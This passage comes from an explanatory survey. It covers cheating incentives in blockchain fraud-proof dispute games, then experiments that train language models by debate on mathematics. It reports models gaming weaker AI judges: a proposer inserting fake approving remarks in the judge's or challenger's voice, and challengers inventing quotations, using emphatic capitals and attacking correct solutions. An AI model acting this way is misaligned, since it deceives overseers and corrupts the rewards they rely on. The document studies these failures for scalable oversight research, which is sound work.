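A proposer can submit a wrong result and then challenge it under another name to collect the prize. Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example in which the deposit is 10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and the expected prize is 1,000. The proposer would lose 10, collect 1,000 on average and do no useful work. They therefore require deposits larger than the expected prize.

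For errors that aren't planted, the reward comes out of the proposer's own deposit, so a proposer who catches itself gets some of its money back. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, analyses a proposer who tries to cheat and challenges itself only after someone else has noticed. If its second identity finishes the dispute first and the winner receives a share α of the deposit, the cheat costs only

(1 − α) · D

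The proposer has little to lose by trying, and the honest challenger gets nothing for its work. The usual remedy is to destroy part of the deposit or put it in a common fund. Truebit pays challengers at most half of the deposit. Withholding part of the deposit also reduces the bounty, as the table shows for D = 100, g = 900 and c = 1.

| Share paid to the winner | Bounty | Cheating rate above which checking pays | Cost of being caught, with self-challenge | Checking rate needed |
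|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 2% | 50 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 90 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 100% | 99 | 90.1% |

The third column assumes that the honest challenger receives the bounty. A bounty share of 1% barely covers the cost of checking, even if the proposer always cheats. According to Lee, Arbitrum, one of the two largest rollups, guaranteed winners only 1%, although its governing body could choose to pay more.

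A proposer doesn't even need a second identity. Lee shows that it could auction the right to win the dispute first. Rival challengers would bid almost the whole reward, because losing the race earns them nothing. If n challengers value the reward at amounts spread evenly over a range of width μ, the proposer's average loss is

(1 − α) · D + 2μ/(n + 1)

With α = 0.9, D = 100 and μ = 6, the cheat loses 14 with two bidders and 11 with eleven, so more competition among challengers helps the cheat. But Lee overestimates how many would take part. His condition for entering the auction is μ > c(n + 1), where c now stands for the cost of taking part. This includes only the winner's gain. A bidder with a 1/n chance of winning needs μ > cn(n + 1). With eleven bidders, taking part would have to cost less than 0.045, whereas Lee's condition allows any cost below 0.5.

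Lee proposes holding the reward until all disputes about a result are over and then rewarding whoever challenged promptly. Others could still copy a challenge and try to submit the copy first. To prevent this, he also suggests that challengers commit to hashes of their decisions and reveal the decisions later, which hides them from copiers but requires extra transactions.

### Baseless challenges and delay

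A player who expects to lose a dispute may still gain from the delay it causes. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of a computation whose result decides a payment of 1,000 ETH. The person who owes the money could become the proposer and give a wrong answer on purpose, losing a deposit of 10 ETH to delay the payment. They leave customers to set larger deposits for such tasks.

Deadlines have to be long because an attacker might block an honest player's messages. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) gives this as the reason major rollups allow about a week for challenges.

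*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains that the original form of refereed delegation is easy to stall when there are many players. If the judge eliminates one dishonest player per round and a round takes a week, 50 fake identities can delay the result for almost a year. Running all the disputes at once avoids the delay but may exhaust the honest player's money or computing power. Making the fake identities dispute each other's results doesn't work either, because one of them can post the right result and lose on purpose.

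Newer systems prevent players from deliberately losing disputes over correct claims by having them commit to the whole history of the computation. The judge can then reject any move that contradicts the commitment, and anyone can defend a correct claim. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute system for Arbitrum that resists delay. It runs disputes in parallel, and according to Arbitrum it resolves them within seven days if an honest party has the money to take part. Deposits discourage baseless claims. A week's delay on $3.4 billion at 5% annual interest costs about $3.27 million, and Arbitrum requires a larger deposit than that to post a result.

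Large deposits also burden honest players, so the best size is a compromise. *Fraud Proof Protocols* considers an attacker with budget T, a deposit b for each challenge, and a cost P for answering one. The attacker can afford T/b challenges, so an honest defender needs at most

(T/b) · P + b

which is smallest at b = √(TP). For example, take an attacker with a budget of 1,000,000 and a cost of 1 per answer:

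| Deposit | Challenges the attacker can afford | Money the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100,010 |

The honest side gets its money back but must have it upfront. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, defending against a $1 billion attack would require about $100 million. Nehab and colleagues object that this requirement excludes independent challengers and that a rich enough attacker could win. Their system, Dave, arranges claims in a tournament that lasts two to five challenge periods of about a week each, and a larger attack lengthens it only slightly.

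If the winner of a dispute receives the loser's deposit, an attacker who causes delays by disputing with itself can reuse its money. *AIP BOLD Security Analysis* suggests paying out confiscated deposits only after about six months. The attacker would then need new money for each dispute, and Arbitrum's governing body would have time to stop the payments.

### Many identities sharing one prize

If a fixed prize is split equally among everyone who catches a planted error, a challenger can get more of it by registering several times. To discourage this, Truebit reduces the total prize from J to J/2^(k−1) when there are k challenges. The table shows what happens when one honest challenger and one attacker both catch an error worth 1,000.

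| Attacker's identities | Fixed prize: attacker / honest | Shrinking prize: attacker / honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 / 500 | 250 / 250 |
| 2 | 667 / 333 | 167 / 83 |
| 3 | 750 / 250 | 94 / 31 |
| 9 | 900 / 100 | 1.8 / 0.2 |

Extra identities now cost the attacker money, but they cost the honest challenger even more in proportion. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe how a patient attacker could exploit this by challenging a planted error a hundred times, which wipes out the prize. Honest challengers conclude that checking doesn't pay and leave, and the attacker then submits the false result it wanted accepted from the start. They propose that challengers pick tasks at random. With an average of five honest challengers per task, the chance that at least one checks the false result is above 99%. This assumes that enough of them keep working despite the lost prizes.

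The shrinking prize also means that the full prize, J, must be larger for checking to be profitable. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect proposers to claim the prizes for their own planted errors, so an honest challenger will usually face at least one rival and receive no more than J/4. At a rate of one planted error in 1,000 and a checking cost of 1, J must then exceed 4,000.

Paying each identity for proof that it has done the computation creates a similar problem, because one operator can do the work once and claim under many names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many independent operators such a reward can support. If the total reward doesn't shrink as identities join, an equilibrium in which each operator uses a single identity can have at most

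A = 1 + 2d/r

operators, where d is the cost of an extra identity and r the cost of doing the computation. If d is a tenth of r, the limit is 1.2, so only one operator remains. They estimate that Arbitrum's main chain could support two at a standard setting and 29 if each identity had to do a much larger proof. A reward that shrinks once the number of identities passes a target could support 30 without the larger proof.

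An operator can also copy someone else's result without computing anything. *VeriLLM* (2025), a paper on checking language model output, requires each checker to commit to its own numbers before a random draw decides which ones it must reveal. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces Truebit's prizes with a similar proof that each participant did the computation independently.

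### Bribery

A cheat can also pay challengers to keep quiet. *Calyx* (2025) describes how a program on the blockchain could pay such bribes automatically. Each bribe must at least match the full bounty, because a challenger would earn that much if it spoke up while all the others stayed silent. If the cheat stands to gain g = 900 and the bounty is B = 100, bribing eight challengers costs 800 and leaves a profit of 100, while bribing ten costs 1,000, which is more than the cheat would gain. But if one operator controls all ten identities, a single bribe of 100 is enough to silence them all.

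In Truebit, a proposer could bribe the operators of the Ethereum network to discard data that didn't produce a planted error. The proposer could then claim the prize for catching its own error. To know which data to discard, the operators would need the proposer's secret number. Any of them could report the leak and take half the proposer's deposit, so the attack fails if the deposit is large enough.

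### When a person judges the last step

All these payoffs rely on an exact final check. When two honest companies run the same program under Verde's rules, they produce the same record, so a difference proves that someone is wrong. There is no such check for whether a summary is fair, because honest people can disagree about that, and finding the first point where two people differ would not show whether either of them lied.

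A judge's mistakes also change how large the deposits must be. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, a cheat has at most an 80% chance of losing its deposit, even if somebody challenges every result. With g = 900 and D = 100, deterrence required a 90% chance, so no amount of checking can deter cheating. Raising the deposit to 225 restores deterrence if somebody challenges every false result. But an honest proposer then loses an average of 45 to each baseless challenge. If the challenger receives the whole deposit, baseless challenges are profitable unless the challenger also risks more than 56.25.

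*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) requires the proposer, the challenger and the judge each to put down a deposit they can lose, and concludes that honesty is the best strategy for all three. It assumes that for any wrong result, at least one participant can find the error and demonstrate it at finite cost, but obfuscated arguments violate this assumption.

*Accord* (2026) has human jurors settle disputes, such as whether a freelancer has delivered the agreed work. In its example, three jurors decide who gets $2,000. A juror who votes for the final ruling earns a fee and part of what dissenting jurors lose, so the payoff rewards predicting the ruling, even if it is wrong. An attacker can buy a ruling by bribing jurors or by acquiring a majority of the money jurors stake, so *Accord* accepts only disputes worth less than the cheaper attack would cost. In Truebit,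 bribing a challenger can hide an error, but it can't change the judge's ruling once someone else has challenged.

Some questions contain parts that a person can check reliably. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an event organiser checks an AI-written schedule by looking up whether one speaker's two sessions overlap. The person must be able to do such a check, and its chance of exposing an error must be known. Checking the whole schedule would expose more errors, but the organiser might make mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI advisers work together to resolve their disagreement or isolate its crux, so that a weak judge only has to verify one precise point.

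Planted errors depend less on the judge than Truebit's other devices do. Designers who alter a correct answer know that it is now wrong, so they can pay the challenger for finding the change without asking anyone for a verdict. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones proposers actually make. A challenger trained on altered figures may get very good at spotting them and still miss a subtly misleading argument.

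## Google DeepMind's debate training on mathematics

Mathematics problems with known answers, like planted errors, let researchers tell whether a solution is right even when the judge can't. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used such problems from competitions to study how a debate payoff changes a language model over a long training run. They hid the answers from both the players and the judge, and kept them for measuring the results.

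### How the players earned their rewards

One model, of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it learned nothing during training. A debate ran as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then publishes a solution with a final answer.
2. The challenger reads the solution, also reasons in private, and publishes a short critique.
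3. The judge reads both texts eight separate times and votes each time on whether the final answer is correct.

The rewards were the vote shares described earlier, r for the proposer and 1 − r for the challenger. Players also lost reward for breaking the required format or writing too much, so their payoffs added up to 1 only before these penalties.

To determine which turn deserved credit for a result, a program picked one turn at random for each problem and kept everything before it fixed. The model wrote several versions of that turn, the program continued the debate from each version to the end, and training reinforced the versions that earned more votes. In a two-turn debate, only half of this effort goes into improving solutions. Training with debate also took more steps to reach its best accuracy than training with the judge alone.

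### A small gain in accuracy and a steadier judge

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two simpler methods. In one, the judge voted on solutions from a single proposer. The other based the reward on the true answer and served as an upper bound on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
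| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge alone and the true answers, or about 45% of the gap. That share is uncertain because the result with the true answers comes from a single run. A result one point higher would reduce the share to 37%, and one point lower would raise it to 57%. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

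Accuracy after the peak matters more. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so a developer who stops training late loses little. The lone proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. On a task without an answer key, a developer sees only the reward, and picking the lone proposer's highest-reward version would mean picking one from long after its accuracy peaked. Comparing peaks therefore favours the lone proposer, because the researchers needed the true answers to find its best version.

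To follow the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth. An invented example with 100 solutions shows how judge hacking affects the MCC.

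| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| MCC | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The proposer's reward rises by 0.27 although it solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy barely changes, but the proposer's advantage from being right falls from 0.6 to 0.16, and that advantage drives learning in Rad and colleagues' equation. In the actual training runs, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) deteriorated quickly with a lone proposer but held steady throughout training with a challenger.

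The researchers also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which players forget how to refute lies. They matched each version of a player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. In a cycle, each new version would keep finding ways to beat recent opponents. Instead, the challenger stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%, and no cycle appeared.

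These results are much more encouraging than those of Guan and Hou, whose small models barely changed when trained on prover-estimator debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls the DeepMind results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with an AI judge alone. It also mentions a concurrent project in which training raised accuracy in mathematics but the debaters learned to hack the judge.

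### How the lone proposer fooled the judge

Without a challenger, the proposer learned to insert its own assessments into its solutions, written in the voice of the judge or a nonexistent challenger. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

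In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the letters that remain. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon, and the correct answer is 704. After its calculation, the proposer added approving remarks, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the challenger) and "Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer.

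Tricks that fool the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematics does. When the researchers trained the model on true answers, it did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller when they trained it on the judge's votes. Training on only a fifth of the problems made this difference even clearer. Their explanation is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, removing most of the problems on which a judge is easy to fool might not help much, because a model could learn the tricks from the rest and use them everywhere.

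The impersonation disappeared under debate, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. A made-up endorsement is probably less convincing next to an actual critique, but Kenton and colleagues say they have no detailed explanation of why the judge's performance held up.

Some critiques found real errors, as the game is designed to encourage. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. It assumed that one sum could be as small as 3.62. The challenger objected that no positive numbers give that value, and the judge agreed after working through the algebra. The smallest possible value is about 3.81. The proposer's answer was 15.86 and the correct one was 15.97, so a judge who only checked whether the result looked reasonable would have had no grounds to reject it.

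### Why the challenger needed a word limit

Adding a challenger shifts the risk of judge hacking from the proposer to the challenger. In the early runs without a word limit, long critiques won against almost every solution, right or wrong, so the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The challenger has an advantage because it moves second and can adapt its critique to the solution, whereas the proposer must write one solution that withstands any objection. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The limit applied only to the text the judge sees, so the challenger could still reason in private at any length. All three limits led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, the challenger used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

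The 100-word limit has a drawback, because a subtle error may take longer to explain. If the challenger runs out of space, the judge may accept the wrong solution and training will reinforce it. The limit also counters only the judge's bias toward long critiques. Even with the limit, challengers wrote in capitals and told the judge that it had to rule against a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and debate rules, debate training leads to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

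### What a challenger does with a right answer

The default instructions called the challenger an "Honest Broker" and told it to put truth before winning, expose any error that changed the answer, and confirm the solution if there was none. The challenger often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

The payoff rewards this change. Suppose a correct solution wins all eight votes when the challenger confirms it, so the challenger earns 0. If the challenger objects instead, it still earns 0 if it convinces nobody, and it earns 0.125 if it sways one vote. Objecting can't lower its payoff and sometimes raises it. In one late debate, the proposer correctly found both solutions to a problem about a geometric sequence, but the challenger still called the solution wrong, citing a supposed contradiction in how it treated a special case. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the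 objection. In general, the challenger learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won a vote or two, but rarely a majority.

The researchers also tried instructions that matched the payoff more closely. They told the challenger never to call a solution correct and, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. After training, challengers behaved the same way under both sets of instructions.

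This is a general problem with constant-sum payoffs. When the proposer is right, the two players would ideally agree, but the rule doesn't reward the challenger for agreeing. The problem affects most of the challenger's practice. If the proposer is right in about three quarters of debates, the challenger can win votes in those debates only by misleading the judge.

The proposer can still learn from such debates as long as false objections do less damage than true ones. Suppose false objections take one of eight votes from a right solution, and true objections leave a wrong solution with two votes. The proposer's reward is 0.875 for being right and 0.25 for being wrong, an advantage of 0.625, compared with 0.16 after judge hacking in the invented example. It keeps this advantage even though the challenger attacks every solution, which is why Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest challenger.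 But the critiques are then a poor guide for anyone who wants to use them after training.

A rule could give the challenger a reason to concede while keeping payoffs constant-sum. For example, a challenger whose objection fails could lose points to the proposer. A penalty of 0.2 would make a failed objection to a right answer unprofitable unless it swayed at least two of the eight votes, since each vote is worth 0.125. However, the penalty would also discourage a challenger that has found a real error but doubts it can explain the error, which was also a problem with Demski's 2-point penalty.

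Lechner and colleagues argue that winning is a poor objective for players who are still learning, and propose minimising regret instead. Regret usually means the difference between what a player earned and what it could have earned by playing better. If the judge never made mistakes, a challenger would incur no regret by conceding to a right answer, since no objection could have won. But if the judge could be bluffed, conceding would add regret for every vote a bluff could have gained, so minimising regret would not by itself make the challenger honest.

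### A rebuttal helps a weaker judge

To imitate a judge who can't solve the problems alone, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easily swayed, and the lone proposer fooled it even more easily than the standard judge. Adding a challenger helped, but less than it had with the standard judge. The challenger invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold and capitals. Its valid criticisms mostly concerned copying mistakes.

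Giving the proposer a rebuttal clearly improved accuracy with the weakened judge, bringing it almost to the level of an ordinary debate with the standard judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined no faster. The researchers suggest that the speed of this decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting level.

In one of these debates, the proposer correctly solved a pair of equations, and the challenger urged the judge to check a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for the proposer. Proposers also learned to write in capitals and accuse the challenger in their rebuttals, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

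In preliminary runs, the extra turn did not help the standard judge, because its performance was already stable. This suggests that a developer should add turns where the judge is weak. Improving the judge also helps, according to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which compared 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training. The better a judge could initially separate right answers from wrong ones, the less deeply the model fooled it in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The judge's initial skill predicted less reliably when the hacking would begin.

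### Players told to mislead

The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. In one set of runs, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution so that the final answer would be wrong. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Accuracy therefore started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but it climbed to a similar peak. By the end, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

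The model also learned to ignore the instruction when there was no challenger. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than defending a deliberate mistake, at least at first. With a lone proposer and the weakened judge, this learning took about the first 20% of training, after which the model began to hack the judge.

A challenger told to mislead the judge by attacking right solutions and defending wrong ones didn't improve in the same way. With the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge kept accepting them.

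| Instruction to the challenger | When the proposer is right | When the proposer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm right answers, expose wrong ones | Payoff rewards disobeying | Payoff rewards obeying |
| Attack right answers, defend wrong ones | Payoff rewards obeying | Payoff rewards disobeying |

As the proposer improves, the left-hand case becomes more common, so training works against the honest instruction more often and against the dishonest one less often. The proposer still reached roughly its usual peak accuracy against the dishonest challenger, but the judge performed worse.

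An instruction is only a mild test of misalignment, because a model can easily stop following it. Kenton and colleagues did not test models that had learned to deceive in earlier training, leaving that to later work.

### Variants that did not help

Four other changes failed to reduce judge hacking:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and gave 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. The model hacked this judge faster than it hacked one that voted on single solutions.
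- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to present its solution in short numbered steps, to make checking easier. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.
- **Draws.** Preliminary debates that could end in a draw did no better than the judge alone, and in some cases worse.
- **A frozen challenger.** The same was true of preliminary debates in which an existing model wrote the critiques and didn't learn.

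Comparing two solutions is also a constant-sum game, so competition alone isn't what protected the judge. Neither solution addressed the other's mistakes, and the judge chose between them partly for reasons other than correctness.

The failure of the frozen challenger fits the researchers' hypothesis that a model will eventually find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A frozen challenger and a frozen judge together are still a fixed source, so once the proposer finds a kind of error that the challenger overlooks, training never teaches the challenger to look for it. The results for draws are less informative because Kenton and colleagues give few details, but the results don't support Kovařík's suggestion that a draw could make players more willing to point out flaws that are hard to explain.

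### Paying the challenger for the truth

The challenger's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To find out whether the challenger could do better, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the challenger, using the true answers in two ways.

In the first, the challenger said whether it thought the solution was right and earned a reward if its judgement was correct. It learned to do this well, so the model could recognise wrong solutions. This ability matters because, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate gives a judge better information only if the debaters can classify answers better than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found this when it tested debate without training.

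In the second, the challenger was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Its payoff amounts to r when the solution is right and 1 − r when it is wrong, where r is again the share of votes for the proposer. The players no longer compete over a right solution, because both earn more if the judge accepts it. But the challenger's reward rose only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first opinion too rarely.

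The two results suggest that the challenger's main difficulty is explaining an error to the judge, not noticing it. They also make the constant-sum payoff look like a compromise. It rewards the challenger for attacking right answers, but calculating it requires only the votes. A reward for convincing the judge of the truth would require the answer key that debate is supposed to replace.

### Beyond problems with an answer key

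All of these results come from competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without such a check, such as judging the quality of a piece of writing or a research plan. A judge can test an objection to a calculation by redoing the calculation, but would have more trouble telling a false objection to an essay from a fair one, because the false one may not contradict anything definite.

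The answers also helped the researchers design the game, because they could see which rules preserved accuracy. Without the answers, a developer could still tell from the votes that something was wrong if a challenger won almost every debate. Judge hacking by a lone proposer is harder to notice because it looks like steady progress. A developer without answers would also struggle to choose a word limit, because a challenger who wins half the debates might be exposing real errors or inventing them.

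Mathematics may have made the judge's task harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Finding a fault therefore wasn't enough, and the judge often had to solve the problem itself. In one case, a proposer instructed to mislead gave 1,024 as the smallest number whose square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root all have different whole-number parts. The judge first miscalculated the eighth root, which made 1,024 appear to work, and even recalled it as the known answer. Only after recalculating did it find that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4,096. Scoring only the final answer also means the experiment can't show whether the model's reasoning improved.

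The judge and the players were similar models with similar training, which may not be true of a person supervising a much more capable system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that reading debates on unfamiliar scientific topics raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. The debaters in that study were not trained against a judge, so it doesn't show how well people would withstand a challenger that had learned their weaknesses.

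Kenton and colleagues hope that more accurate rewards will keep models from learning that cheating is acceptable in general, as a coding agent might if it were rewarded for altering its own tests. Their experiment measured only accuracy and the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether debate prevents this. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest training with smaller models and checking the results with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but a false argument that convinced both judges would still count as progress.

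## Other tests of debate rewards with language models

In DeepMind's experiment the players competed for the judge's votes, and the proposer chose its own answer. Other researchers have used different rewards, and some have assigned each player an answer to defend.

### Assigned answers and payment by confidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The debates were about difficult multiple-choice questions on short stories. One player had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Each player's reward was the judge's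 confidence in that player's answer. If the judge was 70% sure of one answer, its defender received 0.7 and the opponent 0.3.

The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the confidence c, ln c, and its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), as rewards. The same nine-point rise in confidence changes the reward by very different amounts under the three rules.

| Judge's confidence rises | Gain, plain confidence | Gain, logarithm | Gain, log-odds |
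|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| From 45% to 54% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| From 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The logarithm mainly rewards a losing player for avoiding total defeat, while log-odds also reward a winning player for making the judge certain. The logarithm also isn't constant-sum. The two players' payoffs add up to −1.39 when the judge is undecided and −4.62 when it is 99% sure, so the players jointly do better by keeping the judge unsure. In practice, plain confidence worked slightly better than the other two rules. Models trained on those rules won 41% and 42% of their debates against a model trained on plain confidence.

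Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers found no such trend in consultancy, where one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent.

When answers are assigned, half of the players defend a false one, so the experiment can't test whether training teaches a model to give true answers. Assigning answers also departs from Irving and colleagues' original game, in which neither player has to lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested both assigned and chosen answers, without training the models. When the models chose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

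### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

A research update on reinforcement learning in debate games, which Kenton and colleagues cite as Wells et al. (2026), describes a concurrent project in which a proposer chose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. The researchers preferred a proposer and a challenger to two proposers, because two models free to choose their answers often gave essentially the same solution and then argued about superficial details.

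In the shorter version of the game, the challenger criticised the solution once. The longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the challenger. A weaker model judged the result. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in both versions. It ended between the accuracy of a proposer rewarded by the judge alone and that of one rewarded for correct answers.

But in the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by declaring it inadequate as a proof. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

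Accuracy could still rise because training compared the proposer's attempts at the same problem with one another. It subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so a general fall in acceptance made no difference as long as correct solutions still earned higher rewards than wrong ones.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts right solutions | 70% | 15% |
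| Judge accepts wrong solutions | 20% | 1% |
| Proposer's advantage from being right | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Judge's accuracy, if 80% of solutions are right | 72% | 32% |

By the end of training, this judge is less accurate than a coin toss. Yet if four of eight attempts are right, the right ones still earn 0.07 more than the group's average and the wrong ones earn 0.07 less. Early in training this difference was 0.25, so learning has slowed but still favors right attempts.

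A developer who plans to keep only the proposer might accept this, but couldn't tell without an answer key how close the proposer's advantage was to zero.

Wells and colleagues call the results preliminary. The published accuracy curves come from one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the judge alone. When they used the players' own model as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because this judge could classify almost every solution correctly at the start. It too began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly.

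They blame the payoff, which always rewards the challenger for a rejection, and the order of turns, which gives the challenger the last word. They suggest penalizing the challenger heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players make their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would make the game robust or only expose subtler failures.

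### Choosing the best of several outputs

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among finished outputs. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. For each resulting exchange, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was right.

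The team could then calculate which solution a proposer would submit if it drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge rated highest. If the pool has N solutions, the one ranked r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-rated one has a 2% chance of being chosen at n = 1, 18% at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20. The team strengthened the challenger in the same way, by letting it choose the most damaging critique.

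The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players, on 28 problems it usually failed. The problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

- **No challenger.** On programming problems, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the proposer was exploiting the judge. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points.
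- **An ordinary critique.** On programming and Lean problems, adding a challenger lowered the win rate and raised accuracy.
- **A rebuttal.** Accuracy rose further on programming problems and puzzles. On Lean problems it fell while the win rate rose.
- **Stronger critiques and rebuttals.** Selecting the most effective ones made no significant difference to average accuracy.

On programming problems and puzzles, the proposer did worse without a challenger than in debate, even when the team gave it a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Longer text therefore doesn't fully explain debate's advantage on these tasks. On Lean problems, extra thinking helped more than debate.

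Stronger critiques had no effect on average, but their effect differed between problems. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random until every point has been visited. The program must calculate the average number of moves. The proposer guessed a formula that matched the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small stars and found no contradiction, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger critique, the critic said that for two arms of one step each, the formula gives 6 when the right value is 4, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

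Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail in that case. But the correct value is 5, because the walker needs one move to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge therefore relied on a wrong calculation to reject an incorrect program. An equally confident and careless challenger could defeat a correct program in the same way.

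The models also had no private reasoning, so a challenger often raised false objections before it found a real one. This could make the judge doubt the real one too. The team thinks training the challenger may become useful only under stronger pressure on the proposer. Kenton and colleagues' proposer learned tricks on some problems and used them on others, an important effect of training that the team's method can't reproduce because selection works on each problem separately.

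### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, asked whether debate gives a judge better information before any training. A challenger thought through the proposer's solution and then agreed or objected, and the judge could see the challenger's reasons. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer explained its solution without a challenger.

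The researchers measured the judge with the macro-F1 score. For right solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

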